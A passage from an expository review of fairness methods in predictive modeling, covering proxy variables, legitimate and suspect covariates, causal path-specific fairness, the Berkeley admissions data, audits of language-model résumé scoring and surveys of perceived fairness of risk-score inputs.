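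P(default | group, recorded facts, unrecorded facts) = P(default | recorded facts, unrecorded facts)

Real files are incomplete, so group membership usually helps to predict default. If the assumption is true, it helps only because it is correlated with facts missing from the file. In the loan table, the default rate is 0.10 higher for members of s− than for members of s+ with the same education. Suppose that the default rate is 0.20 higher for borrowers without savings than for those with savings, and that at each level of education the share without savings is 0.50 higher in s− than in s+. The difference in savings would then account for the whole 0.10, and group membership itself would have no effect.

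The same 1,000 rows could also arise if savings made no difference and group membership did. Johnson and colleagues call such explanations observationally equivalent, because the bank's records fit both. Adopting the fairness assumption is therefore a choice rather than a finding. The bank gives the group no direct effect on its estimates, even though the group has one in the data.

### Education as a legitimate variable

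To carry out that decision, the bank needs to know how much of education's weight really belongs to the group. Two regressions provide the answer. The first predicts the outcome Y from education x and group s, and the second predicts the group from education:

Y = a + b·x + g·s + e

s = c + λ·x + r

Here b is education's weight with the group included, g is the group's weight, and λ is the slope of the group on education. The leftover terms e and r are uncorrelated with x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

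Y = (a + g·c) + (b + g·λ)·x + (g·r + e)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with education, so a regression that omits the group will give education the weight b + g·λ. In words:

weight with group omitted = weight with group included + (group's weight × slope of group on the covariate)

*Fairness-aware machine learning* applies this formula to pay. In its invented society, everyone earns 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but immigrants get 500 less. Among the ten people in the data, immigrants average 4 years of education and natives 6.6. Each additional year of education lowers the predicted chance of being an immigrant by about 0.056. Multiplying −0.056 by −500 gives 28, so an analyst who leaves out ethnicity will estimate that a year of education adds 128 a month instead of 100, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

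The remedy is to include ethnicity when fitting the model and leave it out when predicting pay. The analyst keeps the weight of 100 on education and replaces the ethnicity term with the same constant for everyone. That constant is 0 if natives were paid correctly and −500 if immigrants were. The paper recommends an average weighted by group size, here −250, so that everyone gets 750 plus 100 for each year of education. The choice of constant affects the total wage bill but not the difference in pay between any two workers.

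Johnson and colleagues use the same estimate for legitimate covariates and set the constant so that the average prediction stays the same. In the loan table, s− makes up 55 per cent of the borrowers and adds 0.10 to the default rate. The bank therefore adds 0.055 to the rates for s+, which gives 0.455 for low education and 0.155 for high, again a gap of 0.30.

The average prediction is still about 0.40 for s− and 0.255 for s+. The difference of about 0.145 arises only because more members of s− have low education. This difference is acceptable under formal equality of opportunity, the principle that anyone may apply and the best qualified should win. The economists Pope and Sydnor applied this estimator to unemployment data, and Yang and Dobbie later applied it to bail data.

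To fit the model, the bank needs to know each past borrower's group, although it doesn't need to know a new applicant's. Žliobaitė's *Fairness-aware machine learning* reports that lawyers nevertheless want the attribute removed from the start. A lender legally barred from recording race cannot calculate b for its own borrowers.

### Education as a suspect variable

Substantive equality of opportunity is more demanding because it requires that everyone have a genuine chance to become well qualified. If members of s− have less education because universities turned them away, the remaining difference of 0.145 is a product of discrimination. In that case, Johnson and colleagues treat education as suspect and, before using it, subtract the part that group membership predicts.

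In the loan table, 82 per cent of s− and 33 per cent of s+ have low education. If low education counts as 1 and high education as 0, a borrower in s− with low education is only 0.18 above the group's average, but one in s+ is 0.67 above. The bank multiplies these distances by education's weight of 0.30 and adds the overall default rate of 0.335:

- s−, low education: 0.335 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.39
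- s−, high education: 0.335 + 0.30 × (0 − 0.82) = 0.09
- s+, low education: 0.335 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.535
- s+, high education: 0.335 + 0.30 × (0 − 0.33) = 0.235

The following table compares the possible estimates. The last column gives the error measure that Johnson and colleagues use, on which lower is better.

| Estimate | s−, low | s+, low | s−, high | s+, high | Gap between group averages | Error |
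|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 13.84 |
| Group dropped | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 13.91 |
| Education legitimate | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.15 | 13.93 |
| Education suspect | 0.39 | 0.535 | 0.09 | 0.235 | 0 | 14.37 |
| Same for everyone | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0 | 14.93 |

The suspect estimate looks unfair to s+. At both levels of education, members of s+ default less often than members of s−, but the bank now rates the s+ members as riskier. If it refuses everyone whose estimate is above 0.20, it will turn away highly educated members of s+, who default 10 per cent of the time, and lend to highly educated members of s−, who default 20 per cent of the time.

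The result makes sense only if one accepts that the education gap is unjust. Only 18 per cent of s− reached the higher level, against 67 per cent of s+, so a member of s− who reached it is much further above their group's average than a member of s+ who did. The estimate rises with that distance and does not depend on the level itself. Johnson and colleagues compare this to university admissions that judge applicants against others from their own region. Average scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, differ by more than 17 per cent between the best and worst states, perhaps partly because of school budgets and test preparation.

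The analogy is weaker for loans than for universities. A college may reasonably think a good score from a poor school understates an applicant's talent. A bank wants to know who will repay, and in this table the highly educated members of s− repay less often than their counterparts in s+. The estimate also corrects individuals by their group's average, so a member of s+ who went to a terrible school is penalized for advantages that other people had. Johnson and colleagues concede that the estimate is only an approximation unless everyone in s+ gained and everyone in s− lost.

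Subtracting the group's average also creates a legal problem, because the bank must know each applicant's group and give different estimates to people from different groups who have the same education. An American court would probably call that disparate treatment.

The suspect estimate and a uniform estimate of 0.335 for everyone both equalise the group averages. (The paper's table prints the uniform figure as 0.35, but 335 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted.) The suspect estimate still uses education and has a smaller error, so a bank that had to equalise the averages would prefer it. Johnson and colleagues suggest using the loss in expected profit, compared with the legitimate estimate, to calculate what a government would have to pay a private bank to lend on these terms.

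Their justification assumes that a suspect variable would have no effect on the outcome if the record were complete. That is plausible for a home address, but not for a degree from an unequal school system. Subtracting the group's part from the address mainly stops the bank from using the address as a stand-in for race, while subtracting it from the degree means ignoring a real difference in risk because of how that difference arose.

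### Both kinds in one model

Most lenders have variables of both kinds. *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning* (2017) also divides variables into three groups: sensitive attributes, explanatory attributes that the analyst leaves unadjusted "for whatever philosophical reasons", and all the others, which need adjusting. The explanatory group may be empty. A bank using this scheme would have to justify each variable it wanted to leave unadjusted.

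Johnson and colleagues' procedure for a mixed model has three steps. The bank first fits a model of default using the group, the legitimate variables and the suspect ones. It then predicts each suspect variable from the group and the legitimate variables together, and subtracts only the group's part of that prediction from the variable. Finally, it predicts default from the legitimate variables and the adjusted suspect ones, using the weights from the first step and leaving the group out.

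Suppose a bank scores neighbourhoods from 0 to 10 for late payments. Borrowers with low education live in areas that score 2 points higher, and members of s− live in areas that score 1 point higher than the areas where equally educated members of s+ live. If education is legitimate and address is suspect, the bank takes 1 point off the score of each borrower in s− but keeps the 2-point difference, because education explains it.

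Johnson and colleagues also describe subtracting everything that the group alone predicts, which they present as a more direct route to the same estimates. The two methods agree only if education is unrelated to the group. With the education levels in the loan table, the shortcut would subtract nearly 2 points, because members of s− are 48 percentage points more likely to have low education. The bank would then treat the education gap as benign in the education column but as unjust when it shows up in an address.

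The classes may also be too rigid, and Johnson and colleagues call for a way to interpolate between them. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) provides one. Its method splits the information that predicts the outcome into components, some of which overlap with the protected attribute, and lets the analyst choose how many of the overlapping ones to keep. Keeping none makes the inputs uncorrelated with the attribute, while keeping all of them preserves full accuracy but may bring bias back. A middle setting is a practical compromise when people disagree about a variable, but it doesn't correspond to any particular view of how much of the education gap is unjust.

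A bank can also correct a finished score without knowing how the software produced it, by treating the score as one more suspect variable. Johnson and colleagues tested this on about 6,500 wine ratings, with colour as the protected attribute. They added one point to the ratings of a random 70 per cent of the white wines, trained their models on the altered ratings and tested them on the originals. An uncorrected random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an average error of 0.87. Correction reduced the error to 0.82 when the other variables were treated as legitimate and to 0.81 when they were all treated as suspect.

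The test was easy. In a linear regression, the weight on colour rose by 0.7 and absorbed all of the added bias, a result Johnson and colleagues call trivial because the bias was random. Real discrimination may fall hardest on some members of a group, such as the best educated. The weight on education would then absorb some of the discrimination, and the correction would not remove it.

### What the data leave open

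Families in s− may care less about schooling, or universities may have refused members of s− for decades. Either history could leave a bank with the same 1,000 borrowers and the same defaults. The legitimate estimate is appropriate under the first history, and the suspect estimate under the second. No test on the loan records can show which history is true, even with a million more borrowers. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as admissions files or school budgets, and people will still disagree about how much inequality between schools makes a gap unjust.

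*Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, the January 2022 revision of the paper, is more cautious about what the data can support. The 2016 abstract promised tools to correct estimates from arbitrary models. The new abstract states that fairness "can only be precisely defined in a full-data scenario", where the analyst observes every covariate, and describes regression as a conservative way to estimate fair models from partial data. This describes the method more accurately, since every real lender has partial data. Even complete data on the borrowers, however, would not settle whether the education gap between them is just.

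### Sex in reoffending scores

The fairness assumption is easier to accept for race in lending than for sex in criminal justice. Courts and police forces use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar records, so scores that leave out sex tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's, according to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023). A judge who relies on such a score may jail a woman who is much less likely to reoffend than her score indicates.

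An invented example shows why fitting a model with sex and predicting without it does not help. Suppose that 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women with a certain record reoffend, and that men make up 80 per cent of defendants whatever their record. A model without sex estimates a 46 per cent risk for everyone with that record. The legitimate estimate is the same, because it gives everyone the average effect of sex. Both overstate the women's risk by 16 points and understate the men's by 4. The variables in the record have the right weights in this example, so the error comes entirely from ignoring sex.

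More generally, when two groups with the same record have different risks, an estimate that ignores the group is too high for the safer group and too low for the riskier one. This helps s−, the group with less education, in the loan table, but it harms women in criminal justice.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* proposes putting sex back into the model, which typically corrects the error but may conflict with the law. It recommends checking either way whether scores are calibrated, meaning that men and women with the same score reoffend at the same rate.

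The size of the error seems to depend on the score and the place. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020) examined the Arnold score for violent offences on data from Kentucky. The rates for men and women with the same score were close enough to count as calibrated, but the men's rate was consistently higher, especially at high scores, which is the direction the theory predicts. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites conflicting evidence on COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. One study found the score calibrated by sex, while another found that it "systematically" placed too many women in high-risk groups.

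The fairness assumption depends on how we read the word "ought". If sex predicts crime only because it stands in for facts missing from the file, a court that ignores sex discards legitimate information about women until someone records those facts. *Unequal Uncertainty* describes a police force whose policy on risk scores lists one such fact, women's greater exposure to gender-based violence, as a driver of their offending. Someone might instead hold that the state ought not to treat a man as more dangerous because of what other men do, much as defenders of the European insurance ruling say about careful young drivers. That position is coherent, but it harms women whose risk the court overstates, and they may lose their liberty as a result.

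### Induced discrimination

In a linear model each variable has a single weight, so the proxy effect is easy to see. Modern lending models are often non-linear, and the influence of education may depend on age, income and many other inputs. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) extends the idea of a proxy effect to such models.

In their main example, loan officers set interest rates by salary and race and ignore zip codes. A company trains a model on those decisions but leaves out race. If salary is unrelated to race and zip code has a correlation of r with race, the model will set rates by salary and zip code, giving zip code r times the weight the officers gave race. With a correlation of 0.6, zip code gets 60 per cent of that weight.

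Grabowicz and colleagues use the term induced discrimination for cases where removing a protected attribute from a model changes the influence of another variable associated with that attribute. They distinguish it from direct discrimination and from indirect discrimination, which they define as the use of a variable whose relationship with the attribute the law does not accept. A variable can pass a business-necessity test and still induce discrimination if it carries more weight than it would in a model that included the attribute. On this view, a European insurer could use engine size, but only with the weight it has when sex is also in the model.

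To keep those influences the same, they fit the full model and average its predictions over the protected attribute. For each applicant, the bank calculates one estimate with the protected attribute set to s− and another with it set to s+, then averages the two, weighting each by that group's share of all borrowers. For applicants with low education in the loan table, this gives 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.455, the same as the legitimate estimate.

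Averaging also works when the group's effect varies with education. Suppose the two groups' default rates were 0.60 and 0.40 with low education, but 0.15 and 0.10 with high education. The bank would predict 0.51 for every applicant with low education and about 0.13 for every applicant with high education. The scheme of Johnson and colleagues handles this case less well, because it classifies the combined effect of a protected and a legitimate variable as legitimate. A bank that kept this effect in the prediction would again give different estimates to people with the same education.

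Grabowicz and colleagues compared averaging with established fairness methods on artificial data and on three standard data sets, covering reoffending, German credit and American incomes. In artificial data where the protected attribute had affected decisions, the influence of a correlated variable grew with the correlation when they dropped the attribute, but stayed steady when they used averaging. On the real data, most of the other methods left smaller gaps between groups than averaging did, but they were less accurate, and they used the protected attribute or changed the influence of variables related to it.

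In one of the artificial tests, the outcome depended on a single variable that was correlated with the protected attribute, and a second variable had no effect on it. Methods designed to remove discrimination by forcing equal results between groups began to judge people by the irrelevant variable as it became more closely correlated with the attribute, because it helped offset the group difference. These experiments used only simple logistic models, and Grabowicz and colleagues leave tests on more complex ones to future work.

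The influences are also hard to separate when a permitted variable nearly duplicates the protected attribute. If almost no members of s− had high education, a bank would have little evidence for deciding how much of the difference in default rates to attribute to education and how much to group. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* notes that a machine-learning algorithm may keep using a proxy after the analyst adds the protected attribute, if the two predict equally well or if the algorithm draws on many variables at once. A variable may therefore be acting as a proxy even if its weight stays the same after that addition.

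Suspect variables need a further step. Suppose an applicant's salary reflects skill but also a premium for being white. Grabowicz and colleagues would first model salary from skill and race, then average out race, and then use the corrected salary to set the interest rate. To do this, the bank needs either data on skill or an employer willing to supply the corrected figure. A bank that skipped this step could truthfully report that race had no influence in its model while still charging Black applicants more because their employers had underpaid them.

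## Classifying variables by their place in a causal graph

A bank that removes an employer's racial premium from an applicant's salary assumes that race affected the salary and that the salary affects repayment. A causal graph records such assumptions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow between two points means that the first variable may directly influence the second. If race affects schooling and schooling affects salary, then schooling lies on a path, or chain of arrows, from race to salary, and statisticians call it a mediator. An arrow doesn't give the size of the influence, which may be zero. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence.

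With a causal graph, an analyst can judge whether each path from the protected attribute to the decision is acceptable, instead of judging whole variables. In a loan decision, for example, the applicant's salary may lie on one path that runs through skill and another that runs through an employer's prejudice. The analyst can accept the first path and reject the second, even though the bank's file contains only one salary.

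### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) label variables on these paths as resolving variables or proxies. The protected attribute influences a resolving variable "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A proxy is also influenced by the attribute, but the analyst has decided that it should not affect the prediction. Typical proxies include a person's name and the language they speak at home.

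A skeptic rejects every path from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a benevolent analyst accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. Resolving variables correspond roughly to legitimate covariates and proxies to suspect ones, but many variables in a large data set will have neither label. If race influences an unlabelled variable, the benevolent analyst will control for that variable and the skeptic will not.

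The skeptic and the benevolent analyst can reach different verdicts even when they agree on every label. Suppose that race affects where people live, their address affects their education, and a bank lends on the basis of education. Both analysts label address a proxy and education a resolving variable. The skeptic accepts the path because it passes through education, while the benevolent analyst objects because it passes through address. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge each path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice.

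Leaving a proxy out of a model may not remove its influence. Suppose living in a certain district lowers an applicant's score on a hiring test by 5 points, because the schools there are worse. An employer who never sees the address still penalises applicants from the district through the test. Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving the model the address so that it can cancel the effect, in this case by adding 5 points for those applicants.

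The employer cannot find those 5 points by comparing average scores. Suppose that belonging to s− lowers scores by another 6 points for other reasons, and that the share of s− is 50 percentage points higher inside the district than outside. The average gap between the two areas is then 5 + (6 × 0.50) = 8 points. An employer who added 8 points would also cancel part of an influence that the benevolent analyst accepts. The right correction is the change in scores that moving people between districts would cause, and estimating it requires causal assumptions as well as data.

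The skeptic's correction needs even more information. To remove the 6 points but keep the influence of education, the model has to add 6 points for each member of s−, which requires data on every applicant's group. An employer without that data may have to drop the test and lose its information about education too. An employer with the data faces the same legal problem as Johnson and colleagues' suspect estimate, because both methods give different results to people with identical records.

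### Berkeley admissions

In 1973 the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) found that the gap disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when they accounted for the department people had applied to.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
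|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Together these departments admitted 44.5 per cent of the men and 30.4 per cent of the women, a gap of about 14 points. In the causal graph, one arrow runs directly from sex to the admission decision. A second path runs through department, because men and women applied to different departments and some were much harder to enter.

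The direct effect is the change in women's admission rate if each department had admitted them at the rate at which it admitted men, with the women's choice of departments unchanged. Their rate would have been 30.2 per cent, almost the same as the real one, so the direct effect is close to zero. The indirect effect is the further change if the women had also chosen departments as the men did. This raises the rate from 30.2 to 44.5 per cent and accounts for the whole gap.

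The result changes if the calculation starts with the men. If each department had admitted its male applicants at its female rate, 51.6 per cent of the men would have got in, 7 points more than actually did. Most of the difference comes from department A, where women did much better than men. Nearly a third of the men applied there but only 6 per cent of the women, so its rates count heavily in the second calculation and hardly at all in the first. Neither calculation supports the charge that committees marked women down.

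Whether Berkeley treated women fairly still depends on how one labels the choice of department. Kilbertus and colleagues use it as their example of a resolving variable. An admissions committee cannot control who applies, and a department that accepts 6 per cent of applicants rejects nearly everyone. But the university decides how many places each department can fund. If it funds few places in the subjects that women prefer, the indirect path also runs through the university's own decision. Bickel and colleagues thought that women's earlier education and upbringing had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. A committee accused of bias could therefore reasonably cite department choice in its defence, but the university could not easily use it to defend its budget.

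### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The Berkeley calculation is a simple case of a path-specific effect. The analyst imagines changing the protected attribute along some causal paths but not others, and works out how the decision would change. A decision is fair in this sense if the attribute has no effect on it along the forbidden paths.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sort variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators and confounders. Their confounders are variables that the attribute doesn't cause but that may be associated with it. Age is an example in records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used the COMPAS score. Race does not cause age, but racial groups can differ in average age, and age helps predict reoffending. Plečko and Bareinboim call the part of an outcome gap that arises this way spurious.

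Plečko and Bareinboim analyse data in which non-white people were 9 percentage points more likely than white people to be classified as high-risk. They estimate that about 5.7 points of this gap run through the mediators, which are juvenile offences, previous offences and the degree of the charge. Another 4.0 points run through the confounders, age and sex. Together these account for roughly the whole gap, which suggests that any direct effect of race is small.

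They link disparate treatment to the direct path and disparate impact to all three kinds of path. They represent business necessity, which employers use in court to defend a policy's unequal results, as a set of variables whose paths the decision-maker may keep. If the set is empty, all three kinds of path are forbidden. If it contains every mediator and confounder, only the direct path is forbidden.

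In their example, a hypothetical judge allows age, previous offences and the charge but rules out juvenile offences and sex. This splits both the mediators and the confounders into allowed and disallowed variables, so the analyst must divide the 5.7 points and the 4.0 points variable by variable. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), the full version of Plečko and Bareinboim's framework covers such cases.

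Equalising each group's average prediction is simpler, but the separate effects may remain. For example, a score that directly penalises women by 5 points but favours them by 5 points through a mediator has no overall gap. The first version of *Causal Fairness Analysis* proves that, for randomly chosen linear models, the most accurate prediction with equal averages almost never removes all three effects. On the COMPAS data, three standard correction methods greatly reduced the overall gap but did not eliminate all the separate effects.

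An allowed path needs a limit on its influence, just as a permitted variable needs a limit on its weight. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use business necessity to connect two requirements that researchers had thought incompatible. Roughly, the attribute should not affect the prediction along forbidden paths, and along allowed paths its effect on the prediction should match its effect on the real outcome. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) restates both requirements using rates of change, which suit an attribute with many values, such as age, better than a comparison of two groups does.

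Thresholds complicate this requirement. Suppose that differences in education put the risk of default at 49 per cent for everyone in one group and 51 per cent for everyone in another. A bank that refuses anyone above 50 per cent accepts everyone in the first group and no one in the second. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Weak necessity permits the score to reflect the 2-point difference but does not permit the threshold to enlarge it. Strong necessity permits both. A lender that has shown that education predicts repayment has justified the small difference in scores, but it needs a further argument for the much larger difference in approval rates.

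### What "proxy" means

Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to lie downstream of the protected attribute, but other authors use the word differently. Tschantz's survey, *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares definitions based on association, causal influence and intent.

A variable is a proxy by association if it helps to predict the protected attribute. Whether it does depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. An employer in Atlanta who buys hiring software designed for the world market could then be using a proxy that the software's designers had no reason to notice.

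Causal definitions classify a variable by whether the attribute influences it, whether it influences the decision, or both. Definitions based on intent depend instead on whether someone chose the variable to reach a particular group.

Tschantz's example of a duty to gather shopping carts shows how these meanings differ. In 2005 an internal Walmart memo suggested adding physical tasks such as gathering carts to jobs, to discourage unhealthy people from applying. Willingness to gather carts predicts low healthcare costs, so it is a proxy by association. An employer who adds the task to avoid expensive workers also uses it as a proxy by intent. But good health causes both the willingness and the low costs. Because the low costs do not cause the willingness, the task is not a proxy under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition. This seems a weakness in the definition, since the employer is doing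 what most people mean by using a proxy.

Defining proxies by association alone has the opposite problem of including too much. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups, so a test for it is associated with race. But a doctor who uses the test to predict the disease is relying on the gene, and Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race.

Causal definitions can also conflict with one another. When the employer adds 5 points for applicants from a district with poor schools, changing only the address on a form changes the score. One definition in Tschantz's survey counts this as proxy use. Kilbertus and colleagues look at the total effect of the address, including its effect on the test. The 5 points bring that total to zero, so under their definition the correction removes proxy discrimination.

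Tschantz doesn't choose a single definition. He warns that banning all proxies would rule out almost any classification, because most useful variables are at least weak proxies for something.

### Testing the paths in résumé screening

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply path-specific effects to software that scores job applicants. They label education and work experience as business necessity, and name and address as redlining. Real résumés seldom record race or sex, so Yu and colleagues used American population statistics to generate 60,884 artificial ones for five occupations. They then asked language models, and models that also read images, to score each résumé from 0 to 100 for a job.

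There were 120 tests, produced by crossing the occupations with race and sex, three résumé formats and four models per format. In 53, the qualifications path and the redlining path both had statistically significant effects. Only 6 tests showed an effect through qualifications alone, and another 6 through names and addresses alone. In 6 more, a direct and an indirect effect cancelled out, so an auditor who compared average scores would have found nothing wrong.

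The largest finding, which is harder to interpret, is that Yu and colleagues still found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests where résumés gave no explicit information on race or sex. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names and used it. But their own scheme classes a response to a name as redlining rather than a direct effect. They also grouped variables with many values into broader categories to make the estimates stable, so part of the influence of names may have appeared as a direct effect. Either explanation is bad for the employer, but the line between using sex and using a proxy for it seems to depend partly on how finely the auditor codes the names.

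Adding a generated portrait photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 paired tests. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts may not apply to current models.

The test also doesn't determine how variables should be labeled. Women may have fewer years of experience because they took time off to raise children, and some people will regard that difference as unfair even if the job requires experience. Yu and colleagues accept that their classification is a normative choice and that an auditor could use another. An auditor who classified experience as a redlining variable would reach a different conclusion about the same scores.

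### When the graph is unknown

Analysts rarely know the true graph, and overall figures may not reveal it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes two invented universities that each admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. At the first, men are 20 points more likely to choose an easier department, and choosing it raises the chance of admission by 70 points, which produces the gap (0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14). At the second, the committee adds 14 points to men's chances regardless of department. A court could tell the two universities apart from the figures for each department, but not from the overall gap alone.

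Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even complete records may not be enough to tell whether a prediction is discriminatory. They construct two scenarios with a group, an outcome and two other variables. In the first, which could describe lending, group affects income, and income alone affects repayment. In the second, group affects repayment directly, and repayment affects a credit record. The variable that represented income in the first scenario is now the credit record plus a bonus for belonging to one group. They choose the equations so that the variables have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, and the best prediction of repayment uses the same variable. If that variable counts as resolving, the prediction is acceptable in the first scenario but discriminatory in the second.

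The two worlds match only because their equations fit together exactly, which one might dismiss as a coincidence. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such matches arise naturally when people build scores out of other variables. A better answer is that a bank usually knows whether a column contains incomes or calculated scores. That knowledge comes from outside the statistics, as does the school history that regression needs to tell a legitimate variable from a suspect one.

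Berkeley's records have a gap of this kind. Calculating the direct effect requires assuming that no unrecorded fact influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. If only exceptionally well-prepared women applied to department A, it could have admitted 82 per cent of them and still been biased against women.

Software that learns causal graphs from data has not solved the problem. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran three such methods on the Adult data set, a standard collection of American census records on income. The methods did not agree on any fully directed path from race, sex, age or marital status to income. The paper recommends publishing the competing graphs and their assumptions on a "Causal Card" instead of declaring a system fair or unfair.

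*FairPFN* (2025) instead presents a model that reduces a protected attribute's causal influence without requiring the user to supply a causal graph. But the paper leaves the removal of particular paths to future work and mentions business necessity variables only as a possible extension. This limits the model's use in employment or lending, where much of the argument is about which influences to keep. An employer could use it to reduce the influence of sex, but could not specify that the part running through a relevant qualification should stay.

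A more modest approach is to draw the most plausible graph and check how wrong it would have to be to change the verdict. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, developed tools that measure how unfair a model could become if there are unrecorded causes of a given strength, and tried them on data about law students and on a survey of British health service staff. A court should give a finding little weight if a weak unrecorded cause could reverse it.

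### Who labels the paths

As with Johnson and colleagues' three classes, the mathematics doesn't determine which paths are acceptable. Every method needs someone to make that judgement, but a graph at least makes it specific. People who argue about whether Berkeley was biased can find that they agree about the admissions committees and disagree only about the arrow from sex to department. Some of that disagreement is factual, and evidence about school advice or research funding could narrow it.

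The judgement is more worrying when the institution being examined makes it. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. An employer with that freedom could label every mediator a business necessity and then truthfully report that it found no forbidden effect. A court or regulator can prevent this by setting the labels before the employer measures anything.

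### Whether race and sex are separate causes

A graph with an arrow from sex to department choice treats them as two separate things, one of which causes the other. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that social relations and meanings make up a group such as women, so many features that a graph shows as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. On their view, an analyst can't change sex while holding those features fixed and still be talking about the same category.

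An employer who refuses anyone unwilling to work on Saturdays turns away observant Jews. A causal graph would show religion affecting the decision indirectly, through Sabbath observance. But keeping the Sabbath is part of practising the religion. Asking how the employer would treat a Christian who kept it for the same reasons doesn't isolate the effect of religion, because that Christian would share much of the religion.

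The objection is most serious for the distinction between direct and indirect effects, which depends on where the attribute ends and its consequences begin. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes, drawing on philosophy and social science, that counterfactual methods may require an incoherent theory of what race is.

Plečko and Bareinboim reply that nobody intends to change a person's race, and that the formal language only lets analysts compare imagined situations. That answers a practical worry about experiments, but not the charge that the imagined situation is incoherent. Kilbertus and colleagues reply more convincingly by proposing to intervene on proxies instead. A researcher can change the name on a résumé without any theory of what race is, and the result shows how an employer responds to names, but not how much of a gap is due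 to race as a whole.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest a different kind of diagram, which they call constitutive. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that its links show the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category, and that a causal diagram can be converted into a constitutive one. People can then debate whether acting on one of those features is discriminatory. This seems closer to how people argue about the Saturday rule. But such a diagram does not divide a 14-point gap into parts, so a court would need another method to determine how much of a disparity an employer has justified.

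### Rules that leave everyone worse off

A causal rule can have bad results even when the graph is known and the labels are agreed. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study several such rules, including path-specific fairness, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that, for almost every possible population, any policy that obeys one of these rules has an alternative that everyone in a broad class of stakeholders would prefer. In college admissions, that class includes anyone who values academic preparation or diversity and dislikes neither.

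They show that if a college must remove every influence of race, including its influence on test scores, then under certain conditions it has to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. The rule requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people she might have been had her race been different. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if all of those imagined people have the same chance. Real applicants with the same records as those people must then have that chance too, and repeating the argument extends it to every applicant.

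An invented example shows why such a lottery helps neither group. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two racial groups apply, the college admits 300 from each at random, and 60 per cent of those admitted graduate. If it instead admitted the 300 best-prepared applicants from each group, 80 per cent might graduate. The class would have the same racial mix, and each group would have 240 graduates instead of 180.

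The better policy in this example ranks applicants within their own racial group, which American colleges are no longer allowed to do. A college limited to policies that ignore race may have no option that improves on the lottery for both groups. The comparison also rests only on the policies' results. Someone who believes that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates in order to protect that right, although few people would defend a lottery on that ground.

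The lottery results from forbidding the path through test scores. A college that labelled the scores as resolving could use them and avoid the lottery, but it would keep any disadvantage that unequal schools had already built into the scores.

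## Surveys of which variables people think fair

A college that treats test scores as resolving, or a bank that treats education as legitimate, needs a basis for that label. One possible basis is public opinion, and researchers have surveyed ordinary people about which facts a decision rule may use and why. Most of the evidence is American. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people find automated decisions, of which 23 took place in the United States and 11 concerned criminal justice.

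### Inputs to a reoffending score

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, the commercial risk score. Respondents were told that judges in a Florida county used a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was for the program to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. One sample of 380 roughly matched the census on sex, education and politics. The other 196 respondents worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and were better educated and more liberal than the country as a whole. The table gives the second group's answers, leaving out neutral ones.

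| Input | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
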